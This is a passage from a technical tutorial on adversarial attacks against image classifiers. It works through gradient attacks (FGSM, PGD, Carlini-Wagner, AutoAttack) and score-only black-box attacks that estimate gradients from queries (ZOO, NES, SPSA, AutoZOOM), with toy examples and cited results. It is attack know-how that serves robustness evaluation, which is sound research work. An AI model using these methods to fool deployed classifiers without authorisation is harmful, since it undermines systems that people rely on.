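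The remedy is to rescale the logits before computing the cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues multiply them by t/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two largest logits, treated as a constant. A larger t magnifies the gradient but also pushes p_1 towards 1, which shrinks it, so an intermediate value is best. An earlier version of the method always used t = 1, while the 2025 version recalculates t at every step. With only two classes, their condition for the best t reduces to t = 1 + exp(−t), so t is about 1.28. The gradient is then only 3 or 4% longer than with t = 1, so it isn't surprising that the two versions perform almost identically.

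Yu and colleagues tested the losses on 30 robust models with 100 steps each, and the rescaled loss beat plain cross-entropy on all 30. The biggest difference was on a network that kept 79.1% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but only 40.1% under the rescaled one. On most of the other CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity tests, the gain was two to three percentage points. But rounding can't be the only reason attacks fail, because on one CIFAR-10 network the rescaled attack left 47.1% accuracy, whereas AutoAttack, the much longer set of attacks described below, left 39.8%.

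Cross-entropy has a different problem in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel separately and the attacker wants to change as many labels as possible. A pixel's contribution to the gradient grows as the probability of its true class approaches zero. The total gradient therefore comes mostly from pixels the model already gets wrong, and the attack struggles to change the labels of pixels the model gets right with high confidence. *TsallisPGD* (2026) instead uses a bounded loss with an adjustable peak, which lets the attacker choose which pixels get the most weight.

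### One step, then many

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the simplest attack on the fixed-budget objective. It computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original input, and sets

x = x0 + ε · sign(∇L(x0)).

Every pixel moves by the full budget, up or down depending on the sign of its entry in the gradient. For a linear loss, this is the best possible L-infinity attack. On the two-pixel classifier with ε = 0.15, the method lowers both pixels to 0.35. The margin is then −0.05, so the label is B.

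One step is often enough for an untargeted attack, but rarely for a targeted one. Carlini and Wagner tested the one-step method on Inception-v3, choosing ε separately for each image. It always succeeded when any wrong label counted as success, but only 2% of the time when the target label was chosen at random. An iterative version, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each, succeeded against random targets 99% of the time.

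Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard iterative attack. From the current input x_k it computes

x_(k+1) = Π(x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k))),

where α is the step size and Π is a projection that brings the input back within the budget if the step has left it. For an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. For an L2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it is longer. The attacker often starts from a random point within the budget and may repeat the whole attack from several such points.

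The loss of a neural network has many local maxima, so PGD may not find the highest. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, but for each image the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD, and hence that a model robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

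The conjecture has held up fairly well for adversarially trained models and badly for others. Later attacks reduced the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network only from the published 47.0% to 44.0%. But Croce and Hein found another network whose accuracy was 89.5% under an improved PGD with cross-entropy and 0% when they used a version of DLR instead. Even a hundred thousand restarts might not reveal such a failure, since they would all maximise the same unhelpful loss. The loss is a poor guide to robustness even on robust models. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared two adversarially trained models under 20 steps of PGD and found that their average final losses differed by only 0.052, although their robustness differed.

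### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner's attack, the best-known one that uses the penalised objective, combines the hinge on logits, the binary search for c and a way of keeping pixels within the allowed range. Carlini and Wagner did not rely on clipping every pixel to between 0 and 1 after each step, because clipping changes the input without updating the momentum that some optimisers, including the one they preferred, carry from one step to the next.

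They use a change of variable instead. For each pixel they introduce an unrestricted number w and set

x = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The function tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, so x is between 0 and 1 whatever w is. A pixel of 0.5 corresponds to w = 0. To reach 0.38 and 0.34, as in the best L2 attack on the toy, the two w's have to fall to about −0.245 and −0.332. The attack then minimises

‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x0‖² + c · L

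over w, where the norm is L2 and L is the hinge. There is a price, since the derivative of x with respect to w is 2x(1 − x). It is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but almost zero for one that is nearly black or white, so such pixels are slow to move. (A completely black pixel would need an infinite w, so the implementation uses a factor slightly larger than ½.)

The full attack runs as follows:

1. Choose a value of c.
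2. Adjust w by gradient descent, usually with the Adam optimiser. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 10,000 steps when they compared losses.
3. If the result fools the model, try a smaller c, and otherwise a larger one.
4. Keep the closest successful example and round its pixels to the 256 brightness levels of a real image. If rounding undoes the attack, adjust single pixels until it works again.

The tanh variable mattered less than the loss. With the logit hinge, the average distance against random MNIST targets was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with clipping after each step.

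Carlini and Wagner's attack always succeeded on their undefended networks, and with smaller L2 perturbations than earlier attacks. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, its perturbations averaged 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. But the attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks.

The L-infinity version needs a different distance term. The gradient of the L-infinity norm acts only on the pixel that has changed most, not on one that has changed almost as much, so gradient descent alternates between the two, lowering one pixel's change while raising the other's. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ, which they reduce by a tenth each time the attack gets all changes below it.

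### AutoAttack

The experimenter has to choose PGD's step size, number of steps and loss, and a bad choice can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning.

Its core is Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size wasn't halved at that check. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. The search therefore starts wide and narrows around the best point.

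Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD on 43 models, using the version of ordinary PGD that most often did best. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Loss | Average robust accuracy, ordinary PGD | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with either the Carlini and Wagner loss or DLR made more difference than using the better step sizes. These two losses were close on average, but on individual models the Carlini and Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

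AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the model as robust on that image only if all four fail. The first is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The second is Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation by repeatedly approximating the decision boundary with a flat surface. The fourth is Square Attack, which is score-level, so AutoAttack isn't purely gradient-level.

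Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. None of AutoAttack's four attacks was reliable alone. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy as much as 89 points higher than the best of the four did on the same model. The largest gap was 70 points for the Square Attack and 59 for FAB, while the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind. The Square Attack was still the strongest on most of the MNIST models, including Mądry and colleagues', which kept 88.6% accuracy under it and 90.6% under the best gradient attack.

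### How good the attacks are

Nobody knows the smallest perturbation that fools a large network. AttackBench estimates it for each image by running many attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks this way on five CIFAR-10 models, and a selection of them on four ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

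They score attacks by what they call optimality. An attack scores 100% if it matches the smallest known perturbation on every image, and 0% if it finds no adversarial example within the largest of these distances. Suppose the smallest known distances for two images are 0.1 and 0.3, and an attack finds 0.15 and 0.3. Its average distance is 0.225. An average of 0.2 would score 100% and an average of 0.3 would score 0%, so the attack scores 75%.

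In L-infinity, the targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD came first on CIFAR-10 with 97.6% and 97.5%, although, as fixed-budget attacks, they needed a search over ε to produce distances. In L2, Auto-PGD tied at 92.9% with DDN, an attack that adjusts the direction and length of the perturbation separately. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all normalised the gradient so that its length didn't determine the step length. The L-infinity version of Carlini and Wagner's attack was among the worst, with 62.5%, but it normally uses many more steps than the limit allowed.

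Scores could differ more between implementations of the same attack than between different attacks. In L1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a public library of attacks, scored 26%. The ART version used five random starts instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in L-infinity, the original code scored 39.1%, against 97% for the version in another library, which used DLR by default instead of cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors, including one in an implementation of DeepFool that crashed on certain labels when it processed images in batches. A weak result for PGD or DeepFool may therefore be due to the library the experimenter used.

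AttackBench ranks only gradient-based attacks on images. It scores each attack against the best of those tested, so a stronger new attack would lower every existing score. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still recommends AttackBench for choosing an attack, because the benchmark tests whether robustness tests are reliable.

AutoAttack was still the standard in September 2026, when *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) described it as the tool behind RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. Single attacks have come close to its results with much less computation. On one of the strongest CIFAR-10 models in Yu and colleagues' comparison, their attack reduced accuracy to 65.95% in 100 steps, while AutoAttack reduced it to 65.87% in at least 4,900. The Probability Margin Attack in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual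 Attacks* (2024), which uses a margin computed from probabilities, also outperformed earlier single attacks. Carlini and Wagner found a similar loss unreliable in 2016, but they tested it on undefended networks, whose probabilities are probably closer to saturation than those of adversarially trained networks.

Some researchers run a shortened AutoAttack to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses 40 steps instead of 100, which makes the models look about half a percentage point more robust than on RobustBench. This is harmless when every model in a comparison is tested the same way, but leading models can differ by less than half a point. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) instead divides a fixed total number of queries among several minimum-norm attacks, so adding an attack doesn't increase the computation needed.

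## Estimating the gradient from scores

A score-level attacker can't run the backward pass, but can query the model at two nearby inputs, compute the loss at each from the scores, and measure the difference. Enough of these comparisons give an estimate of the gradient. The attacker then runs a gradient-level attack using the estimate in place of the true gradient.

Zeroth-order optimisation means minimising a function using only its values. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) dates the estimation of a function's gradient from differences in its values to the 1950s and 1980s. Older derivative-free methods rarely work on images. One standard solver, for example, accepts at most 65,536 variables, fewer than an ImageNet photograph has.

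### The loss, not the label

The attacker estimates the gradient of a loss computed from the scores. Garcia and colleagues define f as the function that assigns each input its label, a whole number from 1 to K, and describe score-level attackers as estimating the derivative of f. But that derivative is zero almost everywhere, which is why gradient-level attacks differentiate a loss instead.

The slip probably comes from a change of notation. Garcia and colleagues' description closely follows Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, where f stands for the attacker's whole objective, distance plus loss. That function does have a useful gradient, and with this meaning of f the description is correct. (The distance term costs no queries, because the attacker knows both images and can differentiate it exactly.)

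The best losses for gradient-level attacks use logits, whereas a score-level attacker usually sees probabilities. This turns out not to matter much. Softmax, as noted earlier, turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so differences between log-probabilities equal differences between logits:

ln Fi − ln Fj = Zi − Zj.

Chen and colleagues build their attack, ZOO, on such differences. For an original class y, their untargeted loss is

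L = max(ln Fy − largest other ln Fi, −κ).

ZOO (Chen et al., 2017) presents its loss on log-probabilities as a new one inspired by the Carlini and Wagner hinge, and justifies the logarithm on the grounds that trained networks often give one class nearly all the probability. In exact arithmetic, the loss is the Carlini and Wagner hinge, max(m, −κ), where m is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, because two classes differ by the same amount in log-probability as in logit. The targeted versions are identical for the same reason. In one of the paper's examples, Inception-v3 recognised a bagel with 97.0% confidence and initially gave the target class, "grand piano", a probability of 0.0006%. The difference is about 12 in both log-probabilities and logits.

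On a computer, rounding can make the two differ. Suppose the two-pixel classifier has a margin of 20. In 32-bit arithmetic the probability of A rounds to 1, so the cross-entropy rounds to 0. But the probability of B is about 0.000000002, which 32-bit numbers can represent accurately, so the difference between the log probabilities still gives the margin of 20. The log difference fails only when the smaller probability rounds to zero. That happens at a margin of roughly 100 with 32-bit numbers, or about 10 if a service rounds its probabilities to four decimals.

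### One pixel at a time

The most direct way to estimate the gradient is to raise and lower each pixel slightly and compare the losses. Let h be the size of the change and let ei be the vector with a 1 at entry i and 0 everywhere else. If the loss is smooth, Taylor's formula gives

L(x + h·ei) = L + hL′ + (h²/2)L″ + (h³/6)L‴ + …

L(x − h·ei) = L − hL′ + (h²/2)L″ − (h³/6)L‴ + …

where L and its derivatives with respect to entry i are all taken at x. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels L and L″. Dividing by 2h then leaves

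[L(x + h·ei) − L(x − h·ei)] / 2h = L′ + (h²/6)L‴ + …

The central difference estimates entry i of the gradient as [L(x + h·ei) − L(x − h·ei)] / (2h). Its error shrinks with the square of h, so halving h makes the error about four times smaller. The forward difference, [L(x + h·ei) − L(x)] / h, needs about half as many queries because it reuses L(x) for every entry, but its error shrinks only in proportion to h.

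On the two-pixel classifier, an attacker with h = 0.01 makes four queries around the original input (0.5, 0.5).

| Input | Probability of A | Probability of B | Margin, ln(A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.50) | 0.7369 | 0.2631 | 1.03 |
| (0.49, 0.50) | 0.7251 | 0.2749 | 0.97 |
| (0.50, 0.51) | 0.7388 | 0.2612 | 1.04 |
| (0.50, 0.49) | 0.7231 | 0.2769 | 0.96 |

The slope for the first pixel is (1.03 − 0.97)/0.02 = 3, and the slope for the second is (1.04 − 0.96)/0.02 = 4. The attacker has recovered the gradient (3, 4) without seeing the weights.

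The answer is exact because the margin is linear. The probability of A is nonlinear, and its true slope with respect to the first pixel is 0.5898. With the same h, a forward difference gives 0.5857, which is 0.7% too low, while the central difference is off by 0.003%.

Central differences take two queries per input entry. An Inception-v3 image (299 × 299 × 3) has 268,203 entries, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries. Even a 64 × 64 colour image needs 24,576. According to Chen and colleagues, a single query takes tens of milliseconds on one graphics processor. At 20 milliseconds per query, one gradient for the Inception-v3 image would take about three hours, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

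### ZOO

ZOO doesn't wait for a whole gradient before changing the image. It uses coordinate descent, which changes an entry as soon as its slope is known:

1. Pick an input entry at random.
2. Estimate its slope with a central difference, using h = 0.0001.
3. Move the entry in the direction that lowers the objective.
4. Repeat with another entry.

In practice, ZOO processes 128 entries at once to use the graphics processor efficiently, so each iteration takes 256 queries. A full pass over the image still takes 536,406 queries, but the attack can succeed before finishing a pass, and each new slope estimate reflects the changes made so far.

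The Adam optimiser sets the size of each move. For every entry it keeps a running average M of the slopes and a running average v of the squared slopes, and it moves the entry by −η·M/√v, where η is the step size. Both averages start at zero, but Adam corrects for this, so the first time ZOO updates an entry, M equals the slope and v equals its square. The entry therefore moves by η however steep the slope is. With η = 0.01, both pixels of the toy example would fall by 0.01, although their slopes are 3 and 4. If the slope at an entry keeps changing sign, M becomes small compared with √v and the moves get shorter.

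These averages can become very out of date, because ZOO updates 128 entries per iteration and returns to a given entry of a full-size Inception-v3 image only about once in 2,100 iterations. Chen and colleagues noticed that after the first success, the optimiser kept lowering the original class's probability when it should have been shrinking the perturbation. They attributed this to stale averages, and resetting the averages after the first success made the final perturbation slightly smaller.

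Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature. The curvature estimate is

[L(x + h·ei) − 2L(x) + L(x − h·ei)] / h²,

and the only extra query it needs is L(x), which serves for all the entries. Adam usually worked better. Rounding may be one reason, although Chen and colleagues don't discuss this. If every loss value is off by up to 0.0000001, then with h = 0.0001 the slope is off by at most 0.001, but the curvature can be off by 40.

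Limited precision also interfered with Carlini and Wagner's tanh variable. Changing this variable barely changes pixels that are almost black or white, as most MNIST pixels are, so their estimated slopes vanished. Chen and colleagues therefore clipped the pixels on MNIST but kept tanh on CIFAR-10, where it converged faster. On Inception-v3 they also fixed c at 10 instead of using binary search, because every extra value of c would have required another computationally intensive attack. To make even one attack feasible, they searched over smaller perturbations and enlarged them, a technique that the next section covers.

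### Random directions

An attacker can also change every pixel at once. Let u be a random direction whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If g is the true gradient and β is small, then

L(x + βu) − L(x) ≈ β(g · u),

where g · u = g1u1 + … + gdud is the slope of the loss in the direction u. This is one number, and the gradient has d unknown entries. But multiplying the slope by u gives a vector that equals g on average. Its first entry is

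(g1u1 + g2u2 + … + gdud) · u1.

The product of two different entries of u averages 0, and u1² averages 1, so only g1 is left. The same argument works for every other entry. Averaging over q random directions gives the estimator

ĝ = the average of [L(x + βu) − L(x)]/β · u.

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) calls this the random gradient-free method. It takes q + 1 queries, however many pixels the image has.

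Here are three directions on the two-pixel classifier with β = 0.01 and the margin as the loss.

| Direction u | New margin | Slope | Slope times u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.050 | 5 | (5, 2.5) |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.975 | −2.5 | (−1.25, 2.5) |
| (−0.5, −1.5) | 0.925 | −7.5 | (3.75, 11.25) |

None of the three vectors is close to (3, 4), but their average, (2.5, 5.42), is only 12 degrees away from it. With two pixels the method has no advantage, since this estimate takes four queries, the same number that gave the exact gradient before. The method is only worthwhile when q is much smaller than d.

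The dot product of each vector (g · u)u in the last column with the true gradient is (g · u)², which can't be negative. So as long as β is small, no direction gives an estimate that points against the gradient, although the estimate may be almost at right angles to it.

Cheng et al. and Tu et al. use directions of length 1 instead, which makes the estimate d times shorter on average. This rarely matters because most attacks take the sign of the estimate or rescale it.

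### Natural evolution strategies

Ilyas and colleagues arrive at almost the same estimator by a different route. Natural evolution strategies, or NES, replaces the loss at x with its average over a cloud of random inputs around x:

J(x) = the average of L(x + σu),

where σ sets the width of the cloud. The probability density of the cloud at a point θ, written π(θ), is proportional to exp(−‖θ − x‖²/2σ²). Moving x changes this density but leaves L(θ) as it was, so

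∇J(x) = ∫ L(θ)∇π(θ) dθ = the average of L(θ)∇ln π(θ),

because ∇π = π∇ln π. For this cloud, ∇ln π(θ) = (θ − x)/σ² = u/σ. Therefore

∇J(x) = the average of L(x + σu) · u/σ.

The formula contains no derivative of L, so the attacker can estimate its value from queries, but the unmodified estimate is extremely noisy. On the two-pixel classifier with σ = 0.01 and u = (1, 0.5), the margin is 1.05 and the sample is 105 × (1, 0.5) = (105, 52.5). Nearly all of this comes from the margin of 1 at the starting point, which contains no information about the slope and adds even more noise when σ is smaller.

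The cure is to use the samples in pairs, u and −u. At x − σu the margin is 0.95, which gives 95 × (−1, −0.5) = (−95, −47.5), and the average of the pair is (5, 2.5). In general the average of a pair is

[L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] / 2σ · u.

This is a central difference in the direction u, multiplied by u. Paired NES is therefore the random-direction estimator with a central difference instead of a forward one, and σ in place of β. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) explain the equivalence step by step in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the same work.

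The attack is projected gradient descent with momentum, using the sign of the estimate. On ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001 and used 50 samples per gradient. According to their text these are 25 pairs, but in their pseudocode the number refers to pairs, which would mean 100 queries. The pseudocode also uses the gradient of the target class's probability, not of its logarithm. This hardly matters here, because ∇F = F∇ln F, so the two gradients have the same direction and signs.

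A third version, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), dates from 1992 and sets each entry of u to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues turned it into an adversarial attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). On the two-pixel classifier, the direction (1, 1) has slope 7 and gives the estimate (7, 7), while (1, −1) has slope −1 and gives (−1, 1). These average to exactly (3, 4), the true gradient, because the two directions happen to be at right angles.

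*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that SPSA needs two queries where finite differences need 2d. This comparison makes SPSA look better than it is, because two queries give a single rough estimate while 2d queries give a nearly exact gradient. Uesato and colleagues tried SPSA, NES and ZOO and thought the choice between them "relatively unimportant". SPSA is still in use; *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) averages 16 samples per gradient to check that ordinary gradient attacks haven't missed anything.

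### How far off the estimate is

The estimate has two kinds of error. The first is bias, which remains however many directions the attacker averages. The average of infinitely many estimates is the gradient of the smoothed loss J, not of L. A smaller β brings the two gradients closer. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* that, for a sufficiently smooth loss, the bias is at most proportional to d·β².

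A small β can still produce a large total change. With β = 0.001, a typical pixel changes by about 0.001, but over 268,203 entries this adds up to an L2 distance of about 0.52, which is larger than the average of 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner used to fool the same network. The random changes rarely alter the label, because almost none of their length lies in a direction that affects it. Smoothing over such a distance isn't always a drawback. Uesato and colleagues suggest that when the loss is very uneven, changes of a finite size may give the attacker more information than the exact slope at one point.

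The second kind of error is variance, which comes from the random choice of directions. It can be calculated exactly when β is small. Rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one. The squared length of a single estimate, (g · u)u, is then

‖g‖² · u1² · (u1² + u2² + … + ud²).

For a normal distribution u1⁴ averages 3, and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1. The squared length is therefore (d + 2)‖g‖² on average. Subtracting ‖g‖², the squared length of the mean, leaves an expected squared error of (d + 1)‖g‖². Averaging over q independent directions divides it by q, so

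relative squared error = (d + 1)/q.

Liu and colleagues stress that reducing β does not change this number. Only using more directions reduces it, and according to *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025), dividing the variance by b takes b or 2b queries, depending on the type of finite difference.

With 100 directions in 268,203 dimensions, the relative squared error is about 2,682. An attacker who always guessed a vector of zeros would have a relative squared error of 1, so by this measure the estimate is far worse than none. But most of the error is in the length. The estimate is about 52 times too long, and an attack that takes signs or rescales doesn't care. (Ilyas and colleagues state in 2018 that the estimate's length is close to the gradient's. That is true of the list of measured slopes, suitably scaled, which is how the 2017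 version puts it, but not of the estimate.)

The cosine similarity measures direction alone. It is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The estimate's component along the gradient averages ‖g‖, and its total length is about ‖g‖ times the square root of 1 + (d + 1)/q, so the cosine is roughly

√(q / (q + d + 1)).

Cheng and colleagues' theorem gives practically the same result for directions of length 1, with d − 1 in place of d + 1.

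| Directions, d = 268,203 | Relative squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 268,204 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 2,682 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 0.19 |
| 268,203 | 1 | 0.71 |

A cosine of 0.019 means the estimate is 88.9 degrees from the true gradient. The last row is also inefficient, because changing one pixel at a time would give an almost exact gradient from the same number of directions. Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions offer no advantage to someone who needs an accurate gradient, at least with standard optimisation methods.

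No other formula would extract much more from the same queries. A hundred slopes determine only the part of the gradient that lies in the space spanned by the hundred directions. On average this part contains 100/268,203 of the gradient's squared length, so even a perfect reconstruction of it has a cosine of about 0.019 with the full gradient. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) makes a similar argument using least squares, the standard way of fitting unknowns to measurements. It shows that least squares is optimal in this situation and that NES comes very close to it. To do better, the attacker has to know something about the gradient in advance, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes.

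### Why a poor estimate is enough

A random vector is also almost at right angles to the gradient. Its cosine with the gradient is typically about 0.002 in absolute value and is as likely to be negative as positive. The estimate from 100 directions has a cosine ten times as large, and it is nearly always positive.

This small advantage accumulates over many steps because the errors in different estimates are independent and largely cancel, while the components along the gradient add up. If the gradient stayed the same for 100 steps, the combined estimate would be as good as one from 10,000 directions, with a cosine of 0.19. The gradient changes only slowly as the image moves. *Prior Convictions* reports a cosine of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack.

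The usual perturbation budgets are also large enough that most of the perturbation can be wasted. Changing every entry of an Inception-v3 image by 0.05, the budget in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 26. Carlini and Wagner needed an average of 0.32 for an untargeted attack, so only about 1.2% of the length has to go in a useful direction. The sign of an estimate from 100 directions has a cosine of about 0.015 with the gradient, slightly more than required. If the network were linear, a single step would be enough for a typical image. Real networks are not linear over such distances, and a targeted attack has further to go, so the attacker takes smaller steps and estimates the gradient again after each.

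Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested how accurate the gradient has to be for a one-step attack. They set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and chose the rest at random, which makes about 60% correct overall. With a budget of 0.05, this fooled the network on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. Most of the gradient was therefore dispensable in this test, but the signs were still much more accurate than those a real score-level attack estimates. An estimate from 100 directions gets only about 50.6% of the signs right if the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, and 60% would take about 28,000 directions. The one-step result therefore can't explain the success of NES without the gains from repeated steps.

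Rough estimates aren't guaranteed to save queries in general. Berahas and colleagues explain that, in the worst case, using one random direction per step requires steps about d times smaller, and about d times as many of them, which cancels the saving. Attacks do better than this because they can stop as soon as the label changes, without having to find the lowest point of the loss.

Finding the smallest perturbation that fools the model requires a more accurate gradient estimate than finding any perturbation that does. Near the decision boundary, most of a step based on a rough estimate adds to the distance from the original input without helping to fool the model. AutoZOOM, Tu and colleagues' attack, therefore estimates the gradient from a single random direction per step until it first fools the model, then averages over more directions to shrink the perturbation.

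### Rounded and noisy scores

So far a smaller h or β has always meant a smaller bias. With inexact scores this is no longer true, because the attacker divides the difference between two scores by h, and any error in the scores gets divided by h too. If each loss value can be off by up to ε, the error of a central difference in one entry is at most

Mh²/6 + ε/h,

where M limits how fast the curvature changes. (This is the one-entry form of a bound in Berahas and colleagues, and ε here is the error in the scores, not the perturbation budget.) The first term grows with h and the second shrinks. The best compromise is h = (3ε/M)^(1/3), so scores with a thousand times more error call for steps ten times larger.

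Suppose, for example, that the two-pixel classifier rounds its probabilities to two decimals and the attacker estimates the gradient of the probability of A. The true gradient is (0.590, 0.786).

| h | Estimate from exact scores | Estimate from rounded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | (0.590, 0.786) | (0, 0) |
| 0.01 | (0.590, 0.786) | (0.5, 1.0) |
| 0.1 | (0.588, 0.783) | (0.60, 0.75) |

At ZOO's setting of 0.0001, rounding hides the change completely. At 0.1 the estimate is nearly right. A change of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps, but the perturbation budget applies only to the final image, so the attacker's queries can exceed it.

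Rounding the scores affects gradient estimates from random directions much less than estimates from single-pixel changes. Suppose the gradient of the margin has length 5, as in the toy example, but is spread over 268,203 entries. Changing one entry by 0.001 then typically changes the margin by about 0.00001. Changing all of them by about 0.001 in a random direction typically changes it by 0.005, about 500 times as much. A service would have to round far more coarsely to hide this larger change.

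If the errors in the scores are random, the attacker can also average them away. If the noise in each measured slope is as large as the typical slope, the variance of the estimate roughly doubles, and the attacker needs about twice as many directions to reach the same cosine. Doubling β halves the noise in the slope but increases the bias. Repeating a query does not reduce rounding error, because it returns the same rounded score. Averaging over new directions helps only if β is large enough to change at least some of the rounded scores.

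Randomness inside the model has a similar effect to noisy scores. If a model randomly resizes or pads each image, the two queries used to compute a score difference go through different transformations, so the difference reflects those transformations as well as the attacker's change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that randomised models were then the most common kind of model on which gradient-free attacks failed. Some defences deliberately add noise to the scores, and a later section examines how well they work.

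The input can be rounded too. A service that accepts only ordinary image files receives each pixel value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. A change of 0.0001 would disappear before it reached the model, and with NES at σ = 0.001, only about 5% of the entries would change. An attacker limited to such files needs a larger h or σ even if the scores are exact.

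## Score-level attacks that need fewer queries

A gradient estimate from the slopes along 100 random directions is almost perpendicular to the true gradient for an Inception-v3 input, and no formula can get a much better estimate from the same 100 slopes. An attack can save queries by using something already known about the gradient, so that each slope provides more information. It can also skip estimating the gradient and use the scores only to check whether a proposed change helped.

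### Searching a smaller space

On Inception-v3, ZOO doesn't search over perturbations with 268,203 independent entries. Chen and colleagues search over small images y of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, and enlarge them to 299 by 299 with bilinear interpolation, a common way of resizing pictures. If D(y) is the enlarged image, the attacker solves

minimise ‖D(y)‖² + c · L(x0 + D(y)).

The photograph x0 keeps its full resolution, and only the perturbation is coarse. With 3,072 unknowns, a full set of central differences takes 6,144 queries instead of 536,406.

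A smaller space helps only if it contains enough of the gradient. If a fraction s of the gradient's length lies in the small space, an estimate from 100 random directions within that space has a cosine of about 0.18s with the full gradient, by the formula in the previous section. An estimate from 100 directions in the full space has a cosine of 0.019, so the small space is better only if s is above about 0.11. A randomly chosen space with 3,072 dimensions contains about that much of the gradient's length, so it would gain nothing. Enlarged images do better because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry averaged the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images over square tiles, and the results still had a fairly high cosine with the original gradients.

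However, a small space may not contain a good adversarial example. In an untargeted test on 150 photographs, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% with an average L2 perturbation of 1.20, while Carlini and Wagner's attack, which used exact gradients, succeeded on all of them with an average of 0.37. Chen and colleagues also limited ZOO to 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, so the small space may not explain the whole gap.

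For hard images, ZOO starts in the small space and enlarges it during the attack. Chen and colleagues tested this with the targeted bagel attack from the previous section. They had chosen that photograph because even an untargeted attack in the 32 × 32 space had failed on it. The attack moved to 64 × 64 after 2,000 iterations and to 128 × 128 after 10,000. In the larger spaces it also used importance sampling, updating pixels more often where the perturbation was already changing most. The team then removed one technique at a time.

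| Version of ZOO | First success | Final L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | iteration 15,227 | 3.43 |
| No gradual enlargement | none in 20,000 iterations | – |
| No importance sampling | iteration 17,403 | 3.63 |
| No reset of Adam's averages | iteration 15,227 | 3.48 |

Without gradual enlargement, the loss fell very slowly, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the size of the search space. These results come from a single image chosen for its difficulty, so they don't show how much each technique usually helps. Even the best version needed about 3.9 million queries to first succeed.

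AutoZOOM searches for a perturbation in a small space, using random directions. Tu and colleagues enlarge the perturbation either by bilinear interpolation or with part of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and restore them. The attacker trains the autoencoder beforehand on other images, without querying the target. The team compared four attacks on Inception-v3, using 50 images and random target classes.

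| Attack | Success rate | Average queries to first success |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO, bilinear | 76% | 2,226,405 |
| ZOO, autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 |
| AutoZOOM, bilinear | 100% | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 |

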